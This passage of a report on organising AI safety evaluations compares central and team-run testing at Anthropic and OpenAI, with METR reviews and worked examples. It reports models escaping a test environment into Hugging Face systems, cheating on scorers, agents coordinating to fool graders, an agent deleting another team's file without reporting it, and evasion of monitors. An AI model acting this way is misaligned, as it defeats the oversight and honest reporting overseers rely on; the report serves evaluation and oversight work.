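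The same article reports that OpenAI now requires a new kind of monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost, which helps explain why the company does not apply it to every model. But this cut-off depends on estimating a model's capability correctly. OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and so had not been monitoring it.

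Monitoring a model while it works is not evaluation, but a lab that uses estimated capability to decide which models get a full evaluation could make the same mistake. The models it underestimated would be the ones it most needed to test.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and puts alignment testing and close monitoring in the internal deployment stage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs these decisions. Most of it dated from December 2023, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August, so its triggers may change.

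The table sets the two labs side by side.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs and runs evaluations | In-house experts | Leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement are responsible for those areas | Whether model teams run any of the tests |
| Who reviews the results | Other staff, and sometimes outsiders | Outside assessors, for alignment, safeguards and monitoring | How often anyone repeats a test |
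| Who can stop a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company has paused training, but its reply on the Preparedness team names no decision-maker | What happens at Anthropic if the two officers disagree |
| What triggers more work | A report every three to six months, a much more capable release, or a much riskier internal model | An early warning, in Astra's case | How Anthropic spots a risky internal model before a full analysis |
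| Models used only internally | Included if Anthropic judges them significantly riskier than earlier ones | Alignment testing is part of internal deployment | How Anthropic treats fine-tuned versions used only internally |
| Classification | Central rules and sign-off, probably central testing | Central reporting line, divided by subject | Whether either lab is federated in practice |

Neither lab's documents describe a central group that audits evaluations run by model teams, which is the feature that would make the lab's organisation mixed. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year. That review checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures and does not assess the substance of the results, so a weak evaluation that was finished on time and properly recorded would pass.

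As another internal check, Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board gets a summary of these reports every quarter. This could help members of a model team challenge a bad evaluation of their own model, if the Risk Report has enough detail for them to recognise the problem.

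### Flagship models and smaller ones

Anthropic publishes less analysis of its smaller models than of its flagships, although its policy doesn't exempt the smaller models from assessment. Both get a system card, but a flagship that is significantly more capable than its predecessors also triggers a separate risk analysis. A smaller model that doesn't advance the frontier, such as Claude Sonnet 5, doesn't trigger one, and Anthropic can leave its wider risk analysis to the next regular report.

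Even there, the smaller model gets little space. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report runs for nearly sixty pages before a part headed "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2", which takes up about one page. The policy permits such grouping to avoid repetition.

| | Flagship that advances the frontier | Smaller model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Yes | Yes |
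| Separate risk analysis at release | Yes | No, because Anthropic has already analysed a model at least as capable |
| Regular Risk Report | Yes, often at length | Yes, but Anthropic can group it with similar models |

The policy doesn't fix particular tests for any model in advance, so it has no list of tests that a smaller model may skip. The separate analysis can be omitted because Anthropic has already examined a model at least as capable, so this exemption is also based on capability.

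That reason does not apply to alignment. The rise in alignment risk from earlier Sonnet models to Sonnet 5, for example, could not have triggered a separate analysis, because the trigger for released models depends only on capability. A team working on a small model could therefore have a good reason to run fewer capability tests, but would need a different reason to run fewer alignment tests.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

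METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026) tested how well an outsider could judge this work. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

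Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 15, 2026. METR agreed, but for a different reason. According to 春夏冬, its reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were also not confident that the methods in Anthropic's report would have detected a higher risk.

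That second point makes the "low" verdict much less informative, just as a clean result from a weak team meant little in the ten-model example. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion and still consider the methods inadequate.

One of METR's objections concerned a benchmark of how well models can act covertly, which Anthropic used in its report as a stand-in for their ability to get past the company's internal monitoring. METR considered it a poor substitute because it left out some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Later incidents had involved such tactics. Some of the incidents also fitted a type of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on that part of the report's reasoning.

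The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, showing worrying behaviour by models and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items and have people try to defeat the whole monitoring system. It also wanted Anthropic to add to its list the danger that AI might undermine the company's own safety decisions.

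A careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. METR was better placed to judge it, but was still reading the lab's own account of its testing, and a reviewer working from such an account can find a bad argument more easily than a badly run test.

Anthropic had used a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. An earlier review by METR (2026) revealed that the survey summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate to support its conclusion of very low risk. It still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

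Independent tests like these are probably the best protection against a lab's mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model using the system card, a non-public version of the report, and its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete. But Opus 4.6 was publicly released. Outsiders can test an internal model like Model 2 in this way only if the lab provides access, and the public also knows least about such models.

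### More access, and less that readers can check

With greater access, METR came to a different view of Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on the private report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

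Readers could check less of the evidence, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions on risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In October, Anthropic had removed nothing from METR's review, but the reviewers had seen much less.

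Terms that Anthropic announced on October 15, which did not apply to the October review, give METR more freedom. Six METR staff can work inside the company and publish their analysis without its approval, 春夏冬 reports. They have no access to some categories of information, such as customer data and the internal design of the models. Anthropic can still demand the removal of information in categories agreed in advance, and it makes the final decision on what falls into them. METR is allowed to say publicly how much access it had. If Anthropic removed something that supported an important conclusion, outsiders might learn of the removal only from such a statement.

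The rest of METR's staff are walled off from this team's work. Anthropic's other outside partners are at earlier stages, with less access and fewer rights to publish. OpenAI began a similar pilot in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace and a process for settling disputes.

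Reviews this deep take a lot of work. When SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report, it received the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk from known weapons was very small but not negligible, and that the risk from new ones was low but considerably uncertain. The review covered only one section, and Anthropic expects to publish two to four reports a year. Outsiders could not examine every model, snapshot and fine-tuned version this closely, so people inside the lab have to do most of the checking.

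## Deciding which evaluations a central group should run

A central evaluation group seldom has enough staff to test every model in the lab, so somebody has to decide which evaluations it runs and which it leaves to the model teams. One way is to list every model and version, rank them by risk, estimate the work each needs, and then assign the evaluations. Most of the benefit comes from the ranking, which is also the step most likely to go wrong, particularly for alignment.

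### From a list to an assignment

The list needs an entry for every version somebody could use or build on, including fine-tuned versions, internal tools and research models. Each entry should give the owner, the parent model, what has changed since the parent's last evaluation, who can use the version and which tools it has. Teams will leave some versions out, often because they don't think of an experiment as a model. The central group can catch many of these omissions by comparing the list with records the lab keeps for other reasons, such as the log of large training jobs and the register of models answering requests.

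The Frontier Model Forum describes how labs do part of the ranking for dangerous capabilities. Research and assessment staff review the planned training runs together to find those likely to produce a big jump in capability. They consider whether the model is a major launch in the company's most capable series, how much computing power it will need, whether its architecture or algorithms are much better than before, and what kinds of input and output it can handle. A model whose general scores are below the frontier may still deserve a thorough assessment if it can help with laboratory work in a new way. The ability to take in longer texts may not justify one if it adds little to what an attacker can already do.

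Some labs also run quick automated tests during training and treat the scores as early warnings. A sharp rise is a reason to look more closely. A surprisingly low score is too, because the testers may have set up the test badly or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

The ranking should also consider how the lab will use the model. For the most part, people with few resources can misuse a model only once it is widely available, so tests for that kind of misuse, unlike tests for autonomy and deception, can wait until close to launch. A release is usually less risky if the lab can quickly change or withdraw it, although this helps little if the harm is sudden.

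There is no obvious way to combine all this into one number. A lab can instead rank its models separately for each risk area and treat a version as high-risk if it is near the top of any list.

An evaluation can take days to weeks of work for each model, and the estimate has to include time for reading what the model did as well as computing time. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them trying to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems outside the task. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. Neither asking the models whether they had cheated nor reading their written reasoning reliably revealed it, and the institute's staff check the runs by hand before they publish capability results.

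The central group can use the ranking and the estimates to work down the list until it runs out of time. It should keep some time free, because a worrying result makes an evaluation longer and new models appear mid-quarter. The remaining evaluations go to the model teams, with a named person responsible for each. When a team fine-tunes a model or gives it a new tool, the entry is ranked again.

Strict rank order is not quite right, however, because the central group adds most where the team would do badly. A rough measure of what a central evaluation is worth is:

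(chance that the model is dangerous) × (harm if the lab misses it) × (central sensitivity − team sensitivity)

Suppose a flagship model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, a small biology model has a 5% chance, and missing the danger in either would do 10 units of harm. The central group's tests have a sensitivity of 0.9. The flagship team's tests have a sensitivity of 0.6, and the biology team's only 0.2, because nobody on that team knows much about weapons. Compared with the teams' own testing, central testing would prevent an expected 0.10 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.30 units of harm for the flagship and 0.05 × 10 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the biology model. The group should therefore test the biology model first, even though it is half as likely to be dangerous. If the two evaluations need different amounts of work, the group should divide each figure by the staff-days required.

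### What suits the central group and what suits the teams

An evaluation that needs rare expertise is a good candidate for the central group, which can afford specialists that a single team cannot, as with cybersecurity experts at universities. The central group can also find, vet and brief the outside experts whom labs sometimes hire for more complex assessments.

Some test material is also hazardous. Questions about biological weapons can help an attacker, and so can the answers of a model without safeguards. If ten teams hold copies, any of them can leak the material. This argument rests on common sense, not data on leaks, but a lab can easily act on it by keeping the material in one place.

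Keeping test questions away from the people who train the models also helps keep those questions out of the training data. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one testing company's results, uses private test items for this reason. Within a lab, the model team is the group most likely to let a question slip into the training data, even by accident. The model could then score well on an alignment test because it had seen the answers.

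Running a test can be dangerous, as OpenAI's Hugging Face breach showed. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. In a much milder incident at the UK institute, a model given a task that the testers had misconfigured ran code to reach outside internet services, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Central testing doesn't guarantee containment, since even a specialist institute can have this problem, but a lab can secure and watch one test environment more easily than ten.

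A central group may also notice risks from combining models that no single team would notice. If one model is good at coming up with ideas for an attack and another is good at working out the details, someone could use them together. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing models one at a time can miss this risk.

The model team's main advantage is that it knows which prompts and tools work and where the model tends to fail. An assessor who doesn't know these things may conclude that a model can't do something when it can, so assessors at some labs work closely with post-training teams, which refine a model after its initial training. The model team can also start a test the same afternoon, without explaining the model to anyone or waiting in a queue. This speed matters most for tests that the lab repeats often, such as a quick check of each new snapshot.

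The table applies these considerations to some typical evaluations.

| Evaluation | Who should run it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons tests on a version without safeguards | Central group | Rare experts and hazardous material |
| Cyberattack tests with working tools | Central group | Secure containment |
| Alignment tests with secret scenarios, before a major release | Central group | The team should not see the scenarios |
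| Quick capability comparison on every snapshot | Model team | Frequent repetition |
| Check for cheating after each fine-tune | Model team | Speed |
| Finding the most that a new flagship can do | Both | The team knows the model, and the central group can judge the result |

In the last row, the team and the central group share a single evaluation. The team prepares the prompts and tools, and the central group chooses the tasks and scores the answers. This is often better than giving either side the whole evaluation, because the team's knowledge is most useful for getting the model to perform, while its interest in the launch does the most harm when it scores the answers.

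### Separating assessors from developers

The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that develop the models, and it regards this as a way to make assessments more objective. Some developers also appoint reviewers to check the assessors' methods and challenge their assumptions.

A second separation is between the assessors and the people who decide what to do about the results. This lets the assessors concentrate on safety without direct pressure from the project. The decision-makers need enough authority to stop a launch or a training run, and they take formal responsibility for any remaining risk. Without a named person in that role, responsibility can spread across so many teams that nobody is accountable.

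The Forum's report describes what its member companies do and offers these arrangements as options. It gives no figures on whether separated assessors find more dangers. It also excludes methods for determining a model's alignment. Applying its advice to alignment evaluations is still a reasonable inference, because a team with a launch date has the same motive to explain away a bad result in either kind of test.

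Developers under pressure may stop testing too early, but assessors who are too far from the developers may test the model badly and never find the prompt that exposes a danger. Both problems lead a lab to miss dangers. The sensible compromise is to give the two groups separate reporting lines but let them work together every day.

Applied strictly, the first separation rules out a federated lab, because the model teams run the evaluations there. A less strict reading would let a team run a test if someone outside the team scores the results or checks the scoring. Teams can also write down their method and scoring rules before they start, as some labs already do, which makes it harder to change the pass mark after a disappointing result. But evaluation methods are new and testers often discover design flaws halfway through, so a rigid plan can do harm. A team could instead record each change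 with a date and a reason, and the central group could decide whether the reason was good.

### An example with 60 releases

A hypothetical lab has 60 releases in a quarter, counting fine-tuned and internal versions, and rates 20 of them as high-risk. A full evaluation takes 15 staff-days. The central group has 500 staff-days, roughly eight people's work for a quarter, so it can complete 33 evaluations (500 ÷ 15 = 33.3).

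This comparison assumes that the central group has a sensitivity of 0.9, and that the model teams evaluate 95% of their releases with a sensitivity of 0.6 unaided or 0.75 with the central group's support. None of these figures comes from a study.

A central group working alone tests all 20 high-risk releases and has time for 13 of the other 40. In the mixed arrangement, it spends 300 staff-days testing the 20 high-risk releases and the remaining 200 staff-days helping the teams test the other 40 and auditing a sample of their work. The table shows the share of dangerous models that each arrangement finds.

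| Who tests | If 80% of dangerous models are in the high-risk group | If danger is equally common in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Central group alone | 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 13/40) = 78% | 0.9 × 33/60 = 50% |
| Unaided teams | 0.95 × 0.6 = 57% | 0.95 × 0.6 = 57% |
| Mixed | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 86% | 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 78% |

How well the central group does depends mostly on how accurately models are ranked by risk. The central group does better than unaided teams if more than about 46% of the dangerous models are ranked as high-risk. If the ranking were no better than chance, only a third of them would be, and the unaided teams would do better.

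Ranking doesn't change the teams' result because they test nearly everything. Their weakness is sensitivity, which would have to reach 0.82 for them to match the central group's 78%. The example assumes a lower sensitivity for them, even with support.

The mixed arrangement beats the central group alone in both columns. Both arrangements test the 20 high-risk releases in the same way, so the difference comes entirely from the other 40. Working alone, the central group finds 29% of the dangerous models among those 40 (0.9 × 13/40). Supported teams find 71%, and even unaided teams would find 57%.

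The middle row somewhat understates how many dangerous models a federated lab would find, because such a lab has a central group that supports its teams. If that support raised the teams' sensitivity to 0.75, the lab would find 0.95 × 0.75 = 71% of the dangerous models. In the first column, the mixed arrangement scores 29 points higher than unaided teams. About 14 of those points come from the support and 15 from central testing of the high-risk releases. In the second column, support also adds 14 points, but central testing adds only 6. A lab that doubts its own ranking should therefore put more effort into helping its teams.

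The results also depend on how long a full evaluation is assumed to take. If it took 30 staff-days, the central group could complete only 16 evaluations, too few to cover the high-risk list. Working alone, it would find 58% of the dangerous models in the first column, about the same as unaided teams. A mixed lab would have no time left to support the teams and would find 78%.

One objection to the whole comparison is that it doesn't count the teams' time in the mixed and federated arrangements. With 900 staff-days, 400 more than it has, the central group could test all 60 releases and find 90% of the dangerous models regardless of how good the ranking was. That would take six or seven more people. If the teams' evaluations were also full-length, the 38 they complete in the mixed arrangement would take 570 staff-days. So on these numbers, a lab that can hire seven good evaluators should probably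 do that before it asks its teams to do more. The argument for using the teams depends on such evaluators being scarce, or on the teams being able to test their own models in much less time.

Sixty releases a quarter is far more than any lab announces. Google had released four models in seven weeks by November 18, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace, it would release about seven in a quarter, so the rest of a list of 60 would have to be versions that never get a public name.

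Releases also come in bunches. Gray Swan lists three Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, under the dates November 10, 12 and 18. At 15 staff-days each, testing them would take all eight evaluators in the example more than a full working week. A group with enough staff for the quarter can therefore still be short of staff when several models arrive together. It could save time by relying on comparisons between models, since Neon scored only one point above Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. As with smaller models, though, that shortcut is suitable for capability tests but not for alignment tests.

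### Testing the ranking against Gray Swan's results

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. In an example that Faisal gives, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios, repeats each variant five times, and averages the share of runs in which the model cheated.

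Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate of the 20 models. Neon ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index at release. Flash is a cheap model for high-volume use, and 量子位's *谷歌邪修Gemini 3.8 Flash！险胜DeepSeek，姚顺宇：RSI一大步* (2026) reports that it entered a public ranking of agents in 14th place. A lab that ranked these two models by capability would have sent Neon to the central group and might well have left Flash to its own team, even though central testing for cheating was more important for Flash.

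The margins of error are wide but cannot explain such a gap. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. It is very clear that Neon cheats less than Flash, but Opus 5.5 may not cheat less than Neon.

A better objection is that Flash is also older. It came out in early September, eleven weeks before Neon, and belongs to the previous generation, so Google may have improved its training since. Comparisons within a generation show smaller differences. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which came out six days before Neon and ranks below it on the index, cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice Neon's rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol cheated at almost the same rate, 0.8% and 1.1%. A model's tier therefore seems to be a poor guide to how often it cheats, though not always a misleading one.

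Training may matter more than capability. The UK institute concluded that cheating depends largely on the specific techniques used to train a model, including alignment training, and not just on how capable it is. Gray Swan's results fit this, since the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models also rank differently from one risk to another. When Gray Swan tested whether models would follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading, Google's newest models were among the most resistant.

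A lab should therefore prioritise models for alignment evaluation separately from capability evaluation. A model should move up the alignment list if it was trained with a new method or rewarded in a new way, even if its test scores barely change. It should also move up if it is heavily used. Heavy use alone would have raised Flash's priority, because a model that handles a huge number of cheap tasks has many chances to do damage.

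Teams can also run a quick check on every release. Suppose a team runs its model once on each of ten scenarios, picked at random from a set like Gray Swan's, and refers the model to the central group if it cheats in at least three. A model with Flash's average rate would be referred about 99% of the time, and one with Neon's about 4%. The check separates these two because their rates are so far apart. A model with Hydrogen's rate would be referred only 28% of the time, so the check finds extreme cases but misses many moderate ones. It would also fail if the model recognised the test and behaved well because of it.

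In the 60-release example, a misleading risk ranking lowers the detection rate more for a central group working alone than for a mixed arrangement. If only 20% of the misaligned models were in the high-risk group, which is worse than chance, the central group would find 41% of all the misaligned models. The mixed arrangement would find 75%, because the teams would still test the releases wrongly ranked as safe.

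### What embedded evaluators need

The mixed arrangement works only if the model teams can test well, which usually depends on an embedded evaluator, a member of each team who is responsible for its evaluations. The closest equivalent in security is the champion. BSIMM found more security activity in firms that had champions, but a case study of one company suggests that appointing them is not enough.

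Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed the appointment of security champions in five software development teams at a large e-commerce company. They measured how far each team had adopted secure practices and held 15 interviews with champions and developers. Adoption varied widely between teams. The champions differed in their security knowledge and commitment to the role, but agreed that the company's security experts and management gave them too little support.

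Poor support can't easily explain why some teams did better than others, because the champions in all the teams complained of it. The differences in knowledge and commitment are a more likely explanation, though five teams are too few to be sure. Better support might have improved the results of every team without making them more even. A lab therefore probably has to choose its embedded evaluators carefully as well as support them.

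The researchers measured adoption with OWASP SAMM, a software security maturity model from the non-profit OWASP. Teams answer a series of questions about their practices and receive a score of up to 3. OWASP SAMM's *Benchmark Report* gives an average of 1.44 from 30 assessments by outside experts, mostly at multinationals, and says this is probably too high to represent smaller firms. So even large companies typically score only about half the maximum.

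Like BSIMM's, these scores measure practices rather than flaws caught, and they are hard for a team to produce by itself. Cyber Security Coalition's *Scaling AppSec Program* (2024), a practitioner slide deck, describes a 90-question self-assessment that teams found open to interpretation. A typical response was that a question did not apply to "my team". Embedded evaluators grading their own testing would have the same difficulty, so the central group needs to look at some of their actual evaluations.

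Time is the easiest need to calculate. OWASP SAMM recommends giving champions a set number of hours a week for security. Suppose the 40 lower-risk releases in the example come from ten teams, four from each. At 15 staff-days per evaluation, each team would have 60 days of work a quarter, which is a full-time job. Five-day evaluations would take 20 days a quarter, or about a day and a half a week. An evaluator with half a day a week would have about a day and a half for each release, which is enough to run an automated check and read some of the results, but not to find out the most that a model can do. A lab should calculate the hours needed before it appoints an evaluator, and then reduce that person's other work by the same amount.

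Training should cover the tasks the person will do. Security champions get extra training and regular briefings. An embedded evaluator would need to learn how to bring out a model's abilities, how to spot cheating in a record of its actions, and when to stop and call an expert. Knowing when to call an expert is especially important for hazardous subjects, where a generalist could easily misread a result.

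OWASP's *Security Champions Guide* also advises giving champions very simple duties at first and adding to them later. At the author's organisation, champions began by drawing diagrams of how data moved through their team's products and classifying how sensitive it was. Nobody asked them for deep threat analysis, because the priority was a broad picture of the whole organisation. A lab could begin by asking embedded evaluators to keep their team's part of the model list up to date and run the quick check on every release. This would address the central group's biggest gap in coverage, which is models it doesn't know about.

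Expert help also takes staff time. In the example, the central group has 200 staff-days left over, or five for each of the 40 lower-risk releases, and fewer once audits are subtracted. That could cover a planning meeting, answers to questions and a second opinion on odd results. The Cyber Security Coalition's slides describe a company-wide group that provides tools and guidance and meets the leads of all the business units every two weeks. A lab could copy this, but an evaluator can't wait two weeks for an answer a few days before a launch, so there should also be someone to call who is required to answer quickly.

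The example shows roughly how much neglecting this support would matter. If the teams' sensitivity fell from 0.75 to 0.6, the share of dangerous models found by the mixed arrangement would drop from 86% to 83% with a good ranking, and from 78% to 68% with a ranking no better than chance. Support therefore helps most for alignment, where the ranking is least reliable.

The reporting line is the hardest condition to meet, because the embedded evaluator normally works for the manager who wants to launch. The central group could decide the evaluator's pay and promotion while the evaluator's daily work stays in the team. The evaluator would then effectively be on loan from the central group, with more independence but perhaps less of the team's trust. A weaker version keeps the evaluator in the team but gives the central group a say in performance reviews. In either case, the central group should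 receive the results at the same time as the team's manager, so that nobody can quietly ask for reruns until the numbers improve. The manager should not be able to overrule a failed test, and the evaluator should not have to decide alone whether to launch.

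## Setting the minimum every model team must meet

An embedded evaluator with enough time, training and expert help still has to know how much testing is enough. If each evaluator decides this alone, the lab's teams will again test in different ways. The lab can settle the question in advance by setting a minimum bar, the set of evaluation requirements that every model team must meet. The bar only works if someone outside the team can tell whether the team met it.

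### Writing a requirement that someone can check

A bad requirement might read: "Teams should carry out appropriate dangerous-capability testing before significant releases, with reasonable elicitation." No team could fail this, because a team that ran one short quiz could call it appropriate, and a team that ran nothing could say the release wasn't significant.

The table gives a better version, for fine-tuned models in the lowest risk tier.

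| Part of the bar | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any change to a model's weights or tools, or any move to a wider group of users |
| Tests | The lab's biology, chemistry and cybersecurity question sets, plus the ten-scenario cheating check, compared with the last version that had a full evaluation |
| Elicitation | Safeguards off, highest reasoning effort, the tools the product will have, at least 64,000 tokens of output per call, three full runs of each question set |
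| Evidence | Exact versions of the model, harness, questions and grader; all prompts and answers; a note on every answer the scorer could not read |
| Deadline | Results reach the central group two working days before the wider group gets access |
| Decision | If any score is at least five points higher, or the model cheats in three scenarios, the release waits for a named executive outside the team. Otherwise the team's manager can go ahead |

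Each new version is compared with the last fully evaluated version, not its immediate parent, because small gains add up. With parent-only comparisons, five successive fine-tunes that added 4 points apiece would raise a score by 20 points without reaching a five-point threshold.

Repeated runs reduce false alarms. Suppose a set has 200 questions and both versions get half of them right on average. With one run each, the new version would score at least five points higher by luck about one time in six. With three runs each, this would happen about one time in 25.

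The elicitation settings are close to ones already in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of the Beam model and 12 open models at the highest available reasoning effort, with up to 65,536 output tokens per call and three full runs of every automated benchmark. These settings suit question sets, but a simulated cyberattack takes many calls, so the standard would also need to set a minimum total budget across calls for that kind of test.

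The note on unreadable answers comes from the same report. Some models copied a dollar sign literally, so the scorer treated their otherwise clear answers as missing. A team that never read the failed answers would have understated its model's performance.

### Requiring more of riskier models

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of capability assessment that a lab could use as tiers. A relative assessment quickly compares a new model with earlier ones. The new model is cleared if it is broadly weaker than a model that was safe without safeguards, or if it is about as strong as a model that was safe with safeguards and will get the same safeguards. If the comparison can't clear the model, a bottleneck assessment tests it for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe is a barrier to an attacker causing serious harm. The last tier is a threat simulation,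 a costly trial with human volunteers, which the Forum suggests running periodically on representative models. The Forum cautions that real assessments don't always follow this order.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) contains a comparison of the first kind. On chemical and biological tests, the model performed at or below the level of similar open models such as Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. This is decent evidence that releasing it would add little to what people could already get. It is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because if testers missed a danger in the older models, comparing the new model with them would make it look safe too.

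Alignment needs separate tiers, based on training methods and expected use rather than capability. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* suggests two analyses for the upper alignment tier that a team might overlook, one of the developer's internal incidents and one of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. The second matters because a team that trains away every bad behaviour it sees in a test could pass the test without removing the cause.

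### The evidence to keep, and what model reports leave out

If a team doesn't record the exact version of everything it uses in an evaluation, its old results soon become useless for comparison. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* that its graders, datasets and other details change over time, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones.

Public reports give some idea of how uneven such records can be. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, written in consultation with 23 experts. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

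Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included full details of elicitation and a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report no more than 5 of 19.

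The minimum has to fix the format of each test as well as its name, because an easier format can hide a real difference between models. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using an easier format with a single correct answer to pick. When the test's developers later required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A team comparing the two models on the easier format would have cleared o3 as no stronger than o1.

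The comparison covers only three reports and one kind of risk. Its three authors graded the reports against STREAM, a standard they had helped write, though they sent the companies their judgements before finalising them. More importantly, a company may have done testing work that its report leaves out. OpenAI, for example, sets indicative thresholds internally before it tests. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may omit elicitation details because these could help attackers or have commercial value. Neither reason applies to a record that only the central group reads, so an internal minimum can require most of what the public reports omitted.

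Newer assessments cover more companies but address broader questions. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found major differences in scope and depth between the documentation for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. GPT-5's had the most extensive safety evaluation sections, while Grok 4.1's concentrated on areas such as refusals and resistance to attack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores what companies promise, and gives one provider 64% for the transparency of its evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. Published documentation was therefore still uneven in late 2025, but it is unclear whether reporting of elicitation has improved.

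### Why consistent is not the same as effective

Even if every team met the minimum on every release, the lab wouldn't know whether the testing worked. US federal agencies have the same problem with security, and the inspectors general who review them each year use a five-level scale that accounts for it. The *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the levels. FISMA is the law that requires the reviews. The last column of the table applies the levels to one task in a model team.

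| Level | In a federal agency | Elicitation in a model team |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Staff have no formal policies and react to events | The evaluator tries whatever prompts come to mind |
| 2. Defined | Written policies exist, but staff don't follow them consistently | The team has written settings and uses them for some releases |
| 3. Consistently implemented | Staff follow the policies, but the agency lacks measures of whether they work | Every release gets the required settings, and nobody knows how much they miss |
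| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency measures effectiveness and makes changes as a result | The central group repeats some tests with more effort, and the team changes its settings if scores rise |
| 5. Optimised | Policies are routine, and the agency regularly updates them for new threats and technology | The team updates its settings as new models and techniques appear |

The Office of Management and Budget, which issues the guidance for these reviews, regards level 4 as the start of effective security. Level 3 falls short because an agency can apply a control everywhere without knowing whether it stops anything. Likewise, a model team could follow every rule and keep complete records while using a test with a sensitivity of 0.3, which would miss seven in ten dangerous models. Level 4 adds the measurement needed to discover this.

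Inspectors must explain in writing any rating below 4, but they can still judge a programme effective if its controls suit the agency's risks. In CISA's worked example, the inspector calls one area effective with ratings of 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4, which average 3.6, but judges another area, which averages 3.4, not effective.

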